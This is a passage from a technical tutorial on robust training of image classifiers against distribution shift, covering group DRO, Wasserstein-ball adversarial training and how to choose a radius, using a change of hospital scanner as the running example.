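The networks had fitted the training images in the small groups without learning a rule that worked on new images from those groups. To prevent this, the team increased the penalty on large weights from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Group DRO's accuracy in the worst group rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. ERM's fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because the networks could no longer fit all the training images and ERM training sacrifices accuracy in the rare groups. Stopping the training early had a similar effect.

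A further adjustment adds C/√n_g to each group's loss in the training objective, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a tuned constant. The added term is about C/7.5 for a group of 56 images and C/60 for a group of 3,600, so training gives more weight to the smaller groups, which the network is likely to overfit. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

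Training with an ordinary loss but sampling each group equally often is much simpler, however, and achieves most of this improvement. Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods, tuning each by its accuracy on the worst group of a validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Equal sampling failed on a text task, scoring 64.8% against 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. It is still the sensible method to try first when a scanner is rare in the training data.

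A more recent comparison supports using groups, but it used tabular personal data rather than images. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) trained models to predict income on data with equal numbers of people at each education level, then tested them on the original mix. Worst-group accuracy was 0.08 for ERM, 0.56 for group DRO and close to zero for standard DRO. ERM was a weak baseline, with an average accuracy of only 0.55, so the size of the improvement should be treated with caution.

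### A hospital absent from training

Suppose a hospital buys scanner C, which supplied none of the training images. C's images have zero density under the training distribution, so no reweighting can include them. Any distribution that contains them has infinite KL divergence from the training distribution, so C gets zero weight at any finite radius. Group DRO allows every mixture of A and B, which also leaves out C. If the classifier got 60% of C's images wrong, the worst-case error in the ambiguity set would still be 30%.

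Training on the worst group might still help indirectly. If a network has to work well on both A and B, relying on the colours of either one helps it less, and this might make it more accurate on C. The inequality behind DRO does not guarantee this improvement, so it has to be tested by experiment.

WILDS compared ERM with group DRO on tasks whose training and test images come from different sites. The groups were the hospitals, cameras or batches in the training data. The table also includes CivilComments, a text task whose test groups do appear in training. Higher scores are better, and the brackets show the standard deviation across repeated runs.

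| Task | Training groups | Measure | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumour in tissue patches | 3 hospitals | Accuracy | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| iWildCam: animal species | More than 200 camera traps | Macro F1 | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) |
| RxRx1: treatment of cells under a microscope | 33 experimental batches | Accuracy | 29.9 (0.4) | 23.0 (0.3) |
| GlobalWheat: heads of wheat in fields | 18 imaging sessions | Detection accuracy | 51.2 (1.8) | 47.9 (2.0) |
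| CivilComments: toxic comments | Identities mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 (3.6) | 70.0 (2.0) |

Group DRO did not improve on ERM in any of the four image tasks, and it was clearly worse on the camera traps and the cell images. On the text task, where the worst case it trains against includes the test groups, it beat ERM by 14 points.

Camelyon17 is the most relevant task for scanners, because WILDS cites earlier work suggesting that staining accounts for most of the variation between hospitals in similar data. It is also a noisy test. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the 302,436 training patches come from only 30 slides, and the 85,054 test patches come from 10 slides at one other hospital. The 1.9-point gap between ERM and group DRO is far smaller than the variation between runs of the same method. Both methods score well below the 93.2% that ERM reached on new patches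 from the training hospitals.

Reweighting may have worsened results on the camera traps because it concentrates on the camera with the highest loss. Among more than 200 cameras, that one may have poor images or unusual animals, and concentrating on it leaves less weight for cameras that resemble those in the test set. WILDS did not test this explanation. The experiments used ResNets and DenseNets, which were common at the time, and larger pretrained models might behave differently.

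Group DRO is also vulnerable to changes within a group, because it assumes that p(x, y | g) stays fixed. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) compared it with a conditional version on simulated data. Group DRO had the higher worst-case risk when the target inputs had a different distribution from the source inputs. Servicing a scanner or switching to a new batch of stain could cause such a change even at a hospital that is in the training data.

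*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models when the source of the data changes, describes quantile risk minimisation. This method estimates how the loss varies across the training sites and minimises a chosen quantile of it, such as the level that 90% of sites stay below. The quantile also applies to new sites if they are drawn from the same population as the training sites, but a new scanner model may well fall outside that population. Three hospitals are too few to estimate a 90% quantile, though 200 camera traps might be enough.

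### A shift made by collecting the data again

Sampling can shift even when the data come from the same site. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a second test set for ImageNet, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They gathered Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and asked crowd workers which ones showed the named object. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. They then chose 10,000 images so that the selection frequencies in each class matched those of the original.

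Accuracy nevertheless fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Random sampling could explain only about one point. Overfitting to the old test set was also an unlikely cause, because the models kept almost the same ranking and the more accurate ones tended to lose slightly less. Recht and colleagues recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool, which suggested that the selection step caused the drop.

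In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. About ten workers judged each image, so each measured selection frequency was a noisy estimate of the true one. The Flickr pool contained many poor examples, whereas ImageNet had already been filtered. If 7 of 10 workers select an image, its true selection frequency is therefore probably slightly below 70% if it came from the pool and slightly above 70% if it came from ImageNet. As a result, matching the measured frequencies selected harder images for the new test set.

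They illustrate the effect with a simple model in which true selection frequencies follow a Beta(a + 1, b) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(a, b) distribution in the pool. With n workers per image, the new test set is a mixture:

n/(n + a + b) · (ImageNet's distribution) + (a + b)/(n + a + b) · (the pool's distribution).

If a = b = 2 and n = 10, the mixture is 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered pool. Images that only one worker in ten would select are then about twice as common as in the original. More workers per image would shrink the error, but no finite number would remove it.

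Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers to measure the real effect. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the earlier measurements it was slightly higher for the new images, at 73% against 71%. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

A reweighting set can represent this kind of shift, because ImageNet contains both easy and hard images and only their proportions changed. Using group DRO against it would require grouping the training images by selection frequency, and the same noise would put some of them in the wrong group. Group DRO may still work, since supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it can tolerate imperfect groups.

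The episode also affects how to interpret a test on a new scanner. If pathologists discard ambiguous patches from both scanners' images but are slightly less strict with the new scanner's, accuracy will be lower on the new scanner even if the two devices produce identical images. Having the same people judge a mixed set of images, without knowing which scanner each came from, would remove the difference in strictness. If they then select images by matching noisy scores between the two scanners, they need new scores to check that the match is real.

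## Training against a Wasserstein ball

Unlike a reweighting set, a Wasserstein ball can include the images from scanner C, because it limits only how far images may change.

### The cost of changing an image

Everything starts from the transport cost c(z, z₀), the price of turning one labelled image z₀ = (x₀, y₀) into another, z = (x, y). A common choice is

c(z, z₀) = ‖x − x₀‖² if y = y₀, and ∞ if y ≠ y₀,

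where ‖x − x₀‖² is the sum of the squared differences between pixel values. The infinite price rules out any change of label, which matches the definition of measurement shift.

A *coupling* of two distributions P and Q is a plan for turning P into Q. It specifies how much of each source image goes to each destination. Formally, it is a joint distribution M of pairs (Z₀, Z) in which Z₀ on its own follows P and Z on its own follows Q. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

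W_c(P, Q) = inf_M E_M[c(Z, Z₀)].

Suppose that every image is a single pixel and has the same label. The training images have brightness 0.2 and 0.6, and a new camera produces 0.3 and 0.7. If each training image moves up by 0.1, the average squared change in brightness is 0.01. Moving 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.3 would also produce the new images, but the average squared change would be 0.17. The distance is the smaller value, 0.01. The KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite, because no brightness value occurs in both.

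Matched scans give an upper bound on this distance. If a laboratory rescans its training slides on a new scanner, pairing each patch with its own rescan is one possible coupling, so the distance cannot exceed the average transport cost of those pairs. Any ball with at least that radius contains the distribution of the new scanner's images of those slides.

Because the distance between examples with different labels is infinite, every distribution in the ball has exactly the same share of each label as the training data. Data from a hospital where tumours are twice as common therefore lies outside the ball at every radius, even if the hospital uses an identical scanner.

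### From distributions to single images

The worst case over the ball looks like a search over infinitely many distributions. Duality replaces it with a separate search for each training image and a single number γ that links them. Take any coupling that starts from the training data P̂ and stays within the budget, so that E_M[c(Z, Z₀)] ≤ ρ. For any γ ≥ 0,

E_M[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ E_M[ℓ(θ; Z)] + γ(ρ − E_M[c(Z, Z₀)])

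= γρ + E_M[ℓ(θ; Z) − γc(Z, Z₀)]

≤ γρ + E_P̂[φ_γ(θ; Z₀)],

where φ_γ(θ; z₀) = sup_z {ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀)}.

The first line adds a number that is zero or positive, because the plan does not exceed its budget. The last line replaces each image's destination with the best one available to it at a price of γ per unit of cost. This bound holds for every γ, so it also holds for the γ that makes it smallest. At that γ, one can usually pick destinations that spend exactly ρ, if necessary by splitting an image's weight between two equally good destinations. Both inequalities then become equalities. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, state the result for continuous losses and costs:

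sup_{Q: W_c(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ} E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] = inf_{γ ≥ 0} {γρ + E_P̂[φ_γ(θ; Z₀)]}.

The dual is easy to check with a linear loss. Let ℓ(x) = 2x, with squared cost and ρ = 0.25. For a given γ, the best destination maximises 2x − γ(x − x₀)², so each point moves by 1/γ, and φ_γ equals 2x₀ + 1/γ. The dual then minimises 0.25γ + 1/γ, which gives γ = 2. Each point moves 0.5, and the risk rises by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. A direct calculation gives the same result, since an average squared move of 0.25 allows an average move of at most 0.5, which raises a loss of slope 2 by at most 1.0.

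The value of γ is also the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the budget ρ. Here γ is 2, so increasing ρ from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the worst-case loss by about 2 × 0.01, from 1.0 to 1.02.

### An algorithm for deep networks

For a deep network, solving this problem at a chosen ρ is intractable. Sinha and colleagues therefore fix γ and minimise E_P̂[φ_γ(θ; Z₀)] over the weights, which means that they learn the radius only afterwards. Each iteration has four steps:

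1. Draw a training image x₀ with its label y₀.
2. Starting at x₀, adjust the pixels by gradient ascent on ℓ(θ; x, y₀) − γ‖x − x₀‖². Call the result x̂.
3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights, using x̂ in place of x₀ and keeping the label y₀.
4. Take a gradient descent step on the weights.

Step 3 holds x̂ fixed, although new weights would lead to a different x̂. This is valid at a true maximum, where a small change in x̂ has almost no effect on the penalised loss. The penalty does not depend on the weights, so it drops out of the gradient.

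Step 2 is the hard part, and whether it works depends on the size of γ. A loss has smoothness constant L if its gradient with respect to the image changes by at most L per unit of distance. For ℓ(x) = 3x², the gradient is 6x, so L is 6. Subtracting γ(x − x₀)² gives a curve with second derivative 6 − 2γ. If γ = 4, this is −2, so the curve has a single peak at x = 4x₀, which gradient ascent finds. If γ = 2, it is +2, and the curve grows without bound. A network's loss is more irregular than a parabola, so a γ that is too small typically produces several peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one.

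With the squared distance as cost, γ > L/2 is therefore enough. Sinha and colleagues write the condition as γ ≥ L because their general result assumes only half as much curvature in the cost. Under this condition, the algorithm approaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Their implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, which is similar to other forms of adversarial training, since every update of the weights requires several gradient steps on the image. (They used 15.)

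The condition rules out networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and have a kink at zero, so no finite L exists. For such networks, Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard. They used a smooth alternative, the exponential linear unit. In their main test, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the penalised loss had the required curvature for 98% of the training images. When they halved γ to train against larger perturbations, the loss lacked this curvature for more than 10% of the images.

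A γ that satisfies the condition may also be too large to be useful. In the linear example, each point moves by 1/γ, so if γ had to be 1,000, the points would move by 0.001. The loss would rise by only 0.002, and training would barely differ from ERM. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that this is usually the case for deep networks. Even the constant that limits how fast a network's output changes is NP-hard to compute, and known upper bounds for AlexNet, an early image network, are around a million. Bounds on how fast the gradient changes are generally no easier to obtain. In practice, people choose a much smaller γ and accept that the search in step 2 is approximate.

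The MNIST results are consistent with this. All the methods classified at least 99% of unperturbed test digits correctly. The algorithm matched or beat other kinds of adversarial training against small perturbations, but did worse than them against large ones. A change of scanner usually changes pixel values by a large amount, so the part of the theory that has a guarantee is the least relevant to it.

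### What the certificate covers

Sinha and colleagues also provide an upper bound on the worst case that accounts for having only a sample of n training images. Let P₀ be the distribution from which the sample came. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

sup_{Q: W_c(Q, P₀) ≤ ρ} E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ γρ + E_P̂[φ_γ(θ; Z₀)] + ε_n(t)

for every θ, ρ and γ at once. The first two terms are the dual objective, and someone with a trained network can compute them if γ is large enough. The bound is tightest at the radius that training achieved, which is the average cost E_P̂[c(ẑ, Z₀)] of the perturbations, with ẑ the perturbed image and its unchanged label. Near that radius, the first two terms were close to the measured worst case on synthetic two-dimensional data.

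The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues leave it out of their plots and concede that it may be too large for practical use. They show how to avoid it by applying duality directly to the test images, which bounds the average loss under every distribution within ρ of the test set without any extra term. A hospital could run this calculation on its own labelled images before buying a scanner, but it would still need reason to believe that the new scanner's images lie within ρ of the old ones.

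Both versions also need γ to be large enough for gradient ascent to find the true maximum. Otherwise, the computed value of φ_γ may be too low to give an upper bound.

### Small perturbations and the order of the distance

Many papers define the distance with an exponent p, called its order:

W_p(P, Q) = (inf_M E_M[‖X − X₀‖^p])^(1/p),

again with labels fixed, and limit it to a radius ε. The squared cost with budget ρ corresponds to p = 2 and ε = √ρ.

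For small radii, the worst case reduces to a penalty on gradients. Let g_i be the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels of image i. Moving that image a short distance t_i in the most harmful direction raises its loss by about g_i t_i. (If the distance is not Euclidean, g_i uses the matching dual norm. For a limit on the largest change to any pixel value, this is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient.) The adversary, an imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution, therefore maximises

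(1/N) Σ g_i t_i subject to ((1/N) Σ t_i^p)^(1/p) ≤ ε.

Hölder's inequality gives the maximum, so that

worst-case risk ≈ E_P̂[ℓ] + ε · ((1/N) Σ g_i^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The order p of the Wasserstein distance determines how much the penalty depends on the most sensitive images. The penalty is ε times the average gradient norm for p = ∞, the root mean square for p = 2, and the largest norm in the dataset for p = 1. If a dataset has two images with gradient norms of 1 and 3, and ε is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for p = ∞, 0.22 for p = 2 and 0.3 for p = 1.

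Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, prove that the error of this approximation shrinks faster than ε. If p is at least 2 and the gradient changes by at most h per unit of distance, the error is at most hε². Halving the radius halves the penalty but cuts the bound on the error to a quarter. For linear classifiers with logistic or hinge loss, they show that the formula is exact when p = 1 and equals the average loss plus ε times a norm of the weights. Penalties on large weights, which statisticians had long used to prevent overfitting, are thus a form of Wasserstein DRO. For deep networks, the formula is only an approximation for small radii, so the choice of radius has to take its error into account.

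With p = ∞, the constraint becomes a limit on every single move, because no image may travel further than ε. As Gao and colleagues show, the images then no longer compete for a shared budget, and the worst case splits into one problem per image:

sup_{Q: W_∞(Q, P̂) ≤ ε} E_Q[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] = (1/N) Σ max_{‖x − x_i‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(θ; x, y_i).

The right-hand side is the quantity that adversarial training minimises. In practice, the algorithm takes gradient steps on each image and pulls the image back whenever it moves further than ε from the original. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore a form of Wasserstein robust training, and using it against a change of camera assumes that the camera's effect stays within a small ball around each image.

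### How the budget gets spent

The order of the Wasserstein distance strongly affects the error rate. Suppose a classifier labels five images correctly, and the distances from these images to the nearest image it would get wrong are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6.

With an average budget of 0.1, the order-1 ball lets the adversary move the five images by a total of 0.5. Pushing the two images that need the smallest moves into error uses 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is enough to push half of the third image's weight into error. The error is then 2.5 out of 5, or 50%. A limit of 0.1 on each image allows only the first to cross, which gives 20%. The order-2 ball gives 40%, because the squared moves may add up to 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, which is exactly enough for the first two images.

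| Limit on the distance moved | Error at radius 0.1 | Error at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over images (p = 1) | 50% | 92.5% |
| Root mean square (p = 2) | 40% | 83.1% |
| Every image separately (p = ∞) | 20% | 60% |

A sensor alters every image by one rule, which does not depend on how robust the image is or in which direction it is weakest. If a new scanner adds the same colour offset to each of the five images and so moves them all by 0.5, the two images at 0.8 and 1.6 are still classified correctly. At most three can become errors, and only if the offset happens to push all three towards their nearest mistake. But the smallest order-1 ball that is certain to include this shift has a worst-case error of 92.5%, so most of the training effort would go towards distributions that no scanner could produce.

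The same thing happens with real networks. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) search for a nearby misclassified version of each test image, then divide the budget across the test set most effectively, as in the example above. One of their networks, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small photographs in ten classes), had an ordinary accuracy of 84.6%. They measured distance as the largest change to any pixel value and used a radius of 8/255. When the radius limited the distance for each image separately, the most effective attack reduced accuracy to 55.5%. When it limited the root mean square distance across the test set, accuracy fell to 25.2%, and when it limited the average distance, accuracy fell to 12.9%. The true worst-case accuracies may be lower still, because the search can miss closer misclassified versions.

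These large differences also make a robust accuracy hard to interpret when the order isn't reported, because two networks tested at "radius 8/255" may have been attacked by very different adversaries.

### When cross-entropy prefers the wrong classifier

Hu and colleagues found that, with reweighting sets, worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error until the worst-case error reaches 1. A Wasserstein ball avoids this problem because its worst-case error depends on how close each image is to being misclassified. Doubling all five distances in the example would leave the ordinary error at zero and lower the worst-case error under an average budget of 0.1 from 50% to 35%. However, networks train on a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, and a low worst-case surrogate loss does not always mean a low worst-case error.

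Le and colleagues prove two theorems about this mismatch, for balls of every order from 1 to ∞ and with labels fixed. One concerns losses whose worst case always ranks classifiers the same way as their worst-case error, whatever the data and the radius. A loss has this property only if it takes one value for every correct answer and a higher value for every wrong one, apart from a constant that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy lacks this property because its value varies among correct answers. For example, it is 0.51 for a correct answer with a probability of 0.6 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. The hinge and logistic losses also lack the property, as does any smooth loss that would give a useful gradient.

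The other theorem shows how bad the disagreement can get. For any positive radius, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first has no error anywhere in the ball and the second has a worst-case error as close to 100% as one likes, yet the second has the lower worst-case cross-entropy.

This can happen with ten classes and a dataset of one image. Suppose a low-confidence classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.11 everywhere and each of the other nine slightly less. It is always right, but its cross-entropy is −log 0.11 ≈ 2.21. A high-confidence classifier is right with near certainty everywhere except at one point, where it gives the right class 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51. If that point lies slightly further from the image than the radius, an adversary whose budget limits the average distance moved can put 99% of the weight there. The worst-case error is then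 99%, but the worst-case cross-entropy is about 0.99 × 0.71 ≈ 0.71. Minimising the worst-case cross-entropy would therefore select the high-confidence classifier.

Wasserstein training may not be to blame for this. Le and colleagues show that the condition on the loss is the same at a radius of zero, so ordinary training with cross-entropy has the same defect. Their proofs also allow any function as a classifier, including one that changes its prediction at a single isolated point, and a trained network is unlikely to do that.

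There is also a limit to how misleading the surrogate can be. A wrong answer leaves the right class with a probability of at most one half, so it has a cross-entropy of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. It follows that

worst-case error ≤ worst-case cross-entropy / 0.69.

A worst-case cross-entropy of 0.1 therefore guarantees a worst-case error below 15%. The extreme reversals can occur only when the worst-case cross-entropy is near or above 0.69, where it guarantees almost nothing about the error. Robust networks for CIFAR-10 are closer to that range than is desirable. For instance, a worst-case error of 44% implies a worst-case cross-entropy of at least 0.30.

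Le and colleagues compared the same ResNet-18 with eight other trained CIFAR-10 models on the full test set. In one of the eight pairs, the model with the higher robust accuracy also had the higher worst-case cross-entropy at every order they tried. They also found pairs in which one model had an error of 0% and the other had an error of 100% but a lower cross-entropy. Each of these comparisons used a single test image, which they selected to produce the reversal. All the worst cases, including those on the full test set, are estimates from a search and could be too low. The results show that robust accuracy and worst-case cross-entropy can rank trained networks differently, but not that this happens often or that training on cross-entropy tends to produce the worse network.

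A precaution that takes little extra computation is to train with cross-entropy but choose between finished networks, or between checkpoints, by their error on perturbed images.

### Coordinating the perturbations

The algorithm of Sinha and colleagues perturbs each image independently. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show that this can waste part of the budget when γ is small enough to allow large perturbations. In a two-dimensional example, gradient ascent moves the point (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and the point (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00), so the two points switch sides. Swapping their destinations would produce the same perturbed points, with the same losses, but would lower the total squared distance from 36.6 to 28.0. The original perturbations therefore cannot be the worst case.

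They prove that in a true worst case, reassigning points never lowers the total transport cost, however many are reassigned. This property is called cyclical monotonicity, and they use it in two training methods.

One method reassigns destinations within each batch of training images. After some steps of gradient ascent, each image can switch to any destination in the batch that gives it a higher penalised loss, and the ascent continues from there. An image can therefore leave a low local maximum when the ascent from another image has reached a higher one. The other method trains a second network to perturb all the images. Its output is the gradient of a convex function of the input image, which guarantees, by a classical theorem, that the map is cyclically monotone.

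They compared these methods with ERM and several kinds of robust training on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test set, accuracy under an attack that can move each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, and accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer test sets for the same ten classes.

| Training method | Ordinary | Attacked | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Training time (seconds) |
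|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.1 | 0.2 | 87.1 | 83.1 | – |
| Adversarial training (p = ∞) | 90.1 | 50.3 | 80.3 | 76.8 | 659 |
| Penalty, images perturbed independently | 90.1 | 48.9 | 80.3 | 76.2 | 1,320 |
| Penalty with reassignment | 91.4 | 54.5 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 3,612 |
| Penalty with a perturbing network | 91.4 | 57.7 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 4,037 |

Replacing the limit on each image with a Wasserstein penalty did not help by itself. It took twice as long as adversarial training and did slightly worse under attack. Coordination raised accuracy under attack by about 6 to 9 points and recovered some ordinary accuracy.

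The newer test sets tell against all four robust methods. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues present these results as evidence of generalisation, because their two methods beat the other robust ones. ERM, however, was 4.6 points better than the best of them on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.0 points better on CIFAR-10.2. It also lost less accuracy relative to its own ordinary score on both. (On common corruptions, their two methods did beat ERM, by about one point on average.)

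The scale of the attack may explain part of this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the attack's limit, a Euclidean distance of 0.5, is equivalent to changing every value by about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. A slight change of exposure would reach that limit.

The perturbing network makes the adversary a little more like a sensor, since both alter every image by one rule. The network could in principle represent brightness scaling and Gaussian blur, which are gradients of convex functions, but not a one-pixel sideways shift, which is not such a gradient. However, training selects the rule that does the most damage relative to the squared pixel distance it moves the images, and the method doesn't require that rule to resemble the effect of a real camera.

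### Overfitting to the worst case

A network can learn to resist perturbations of its training images better than perturbations of new ones. In robust overfitting, accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising while accuracy on perturbed test images starts to fall. Group DRO has a similar weakness when a network fits every training image in a small group.

The theory gives little protection here. For a network with d weights, the error term in the certificate of Sinha and colleagues grows roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of training images. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so √(d/n) is about 15, while a useful error term would have to be well below 1.

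A weak search during training can also lead the network to make its gradients uninformative, so that gradient ascent fails to find harmful images that still exist. Comparing accuracy under a simple gradient attack and under a more varied set of attacks can reveal this. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured 52.4% accuracy under the simple attack and 48.9% under the varied one for the independently perturbed images in the comparison above. For the perturbing network, they measured 58.1% and 57.7%. The smaller gap is a good sign, but a better attack may still exist.

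The practical defence against robust overfitting is to set aside some images, perturb them with a strong attack at regular intervals during training, and stop when accuracy on them peaks. If those images come from the same scanner as the training data, this procedure finds the best time to stop for the chosen ball. Testing whether the ball contains the next scanner's image distribution requires images from a second device.

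## Choosing the radius

A radius can allow for two different things. The training images are a finite sample, so P̂ differs a little from the distribution P₀ that produced them. The new device's distribution Q* differs from P₀ because the device works differently. By the triangle inequality,

W_p(P̂, Q*) ≤ W_p(P̂, P₀) + W_p(P₀, Q*).

Collecting more images from the old scanner shrinks W_p(P̂, P₀) but has no effect on W_p(P₀, Q*).

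Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep the two allowances separate in a simple case, where each image has a single number attached to it. Their radius is r_K + η, where η is the allowance for a real shift and

r_K = (1/m) √(log(2/β) / (2K))

is the allowance for having only K images. Here 1 − β is the confidence level, and m is a lower bound on the density of the numbers. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, m is 1, and at 95% confidence r_K falls from 0.043 with 1,000 images to 0.0043 with 100,000. The shift allowance η stays the same.

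For whole images, the sampling allowance shrinks much more slowly as the number of images grows. Li and colleagues report that the standard radius for a ball that contains P₀ with high confidence shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) when each example has d > 2 dimensions. For a 224 × 224 colour image, where d is 150,528, going from a thousand images to a million would reduce that radius by about 0.005%. In later theory, researchers therefore dropped the requirement that the ball contain P₀ and controlled the error in the average loss instead, which under suitable conditions allows a radius of order 1/√n.

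### A guarantee for very small radii

*DRO-Augment Framework* (Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis, 2025) restates a guarantee for the gradient-norm penalty, which replaces the search for the worst case. If the radius is of order 1/√n and the loss is smooth enough, the penalised objective differs from the worst-case objective by an amount of order 1/n.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 1/√n is 0.0045. Adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, which is more than 1,200 times as far. The penalty grows in proportion to the radius, but the error bound of Gao and colleagues grows with the square of the radius. At a radius of 5.5, the penalty is about 1,200 times larger and the bound about 1.5 million times larger, so the bound no longer ensures that the penalty is close to the true increase in loss.

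The penalty can still be useful. DRO-Augment treats ρ as a weight and combines the penalty with three kinds of data augmentation. This raised average accuracy on the common corruptions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by about 1.1% compared with augmentation alone, with larger gains on noise and blur. This is evidence that the penalty helps as a regulariser, but ρ no longer measures how large a change of device the network can withstand.

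### How far a change of brightness moves an image

For a 224 × 224 colour image with values between 0 and 1, adding 0.1 to every value gives a Euclidean distance of

0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8.

Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected squared length of 150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 1,505, so its typical length is also 38.8. With so many values, the length hardly varies between images.

Adversarial training on images of this size commonly limits the change to about 3 in Euclidean distance, or to 4/255 in any one value. The table compares these limits with some ordinary changes, ignoring the clipping of values below 0 or above 1.

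| Change | Euclidean distance | Largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness offset of 0.1 | 38.8 | 0.1 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | About 38.8 | About 0.45 |
| Halving the brightness of a mid-grey image | 97 | 0.25 |
| Euclidean limit of 3, spread evenly | 3 | 0.008 |
| Limit of 4/255 on each value | At most 6.1 | 0.016 |

The offset is 13 times the Euclidean limit and about 6 times the limit on each value. The noise matches the offset in Euclidean distance, but its largest change to any single value is more than four times the offset's, so a radius is hard to interpret without its norm.

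These figures describe single images. For the offset, 38.8 is also the exact order-2 Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. Let v be the offset. Pairing each image with its own brighter version costs ‖v‖ = 38.8, and no other pairing costs less, because every pairing moves the average image by v and

E‖X − X₀‖² ≥ ‖E[X − X₀]‖² = ‖v‖².

Noise leaves the average image unchanged, so this argument gives a lower bound of zero. The figure of 38.8 is only an upper bound, because another pairing may need smaller moves. Suppose that one pixel's brightness follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises this to √(0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.316. Stretching the original values away from their mean by about 5% produces the same distribution, with a root mean square move of 0.016 rather than 0.1.

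In practice, the ball's centre, P̂, is a finite set of training images. These images usually lie so far apart that a noisy copy is closer to its own original than to any other image, so the reduction almost disappears and the distance from P̂ to its noisy copies is close to 38.8.

### What else fits in the ball

A ball large enough to include the offset also contains changes that remove the evidence for the label. For example, painting out a 20 × 20 pixel lesion that is 0.2 darker than the tissue around it changes 1,200 values by 0.2, a distance of √(1,200 × 0.04) ≈ 6.9. The offset needs a radius of 38.8, more than five times larger. Within that radius, an adversary could paint out a lesion with a contrast of 0.1 even if it filled the whole image, or change every value in a 44 × 44 patch of a photograph by 0.5. Even the customary limit of 3 is enough to erase the 20 × 20 lesion if its contrast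 is below 0.087.

Turning one photograph into a different one is harder. If the values in two unrelated photographs are independent, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.25, the photographs are roughly √2 × 0.25 × 388 ≈ 137 apart. A limit of 38.8 on each image rules out that replacement, but the nearest photograph of another class may be much closer than a typical one.

A limit on the average change still lets the adversary replace some images with photographs of other classes while keeping the old labels. With an order-2 radius of 38.8, it can replace (38.8/137)² ≈ 8% of the images this way. With order 1 and the same radius, the fraction is 38.8/137 ≈ 28%. Training against such a ball therefore partly amounts to training on wrong labels.

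So with plain pixel distance, there may be no good radius. A small ball leaves out the brightness change, and a large one includes images that no classifier could label correctly. This is because pixel distance is the same for a uniform change of brightness as for a local change with the same sum of squares. If the distance ignored each image's average brightness, the uniform change would have a distance of zero, while painting out the lesion would still have a distance of almost 6.9.

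### Estimating the radius and tuning it

Paired captures from the old and new devices give a starting value:

1. Align the pairs, then resize and normalise them exactly as for training. Dividing pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.225, for example, multiplies every distance by 4.4.
2. Measure the distance within each pair, using the norm that the training method uses.
3. Combine the distances according to the order of the ball: the mean for p = 1, the root mean square for p = 2 and the maximum for p = ∞. Distances of 20, 25, 30 and 60 give radii of 33.8, 37.2 and 60.
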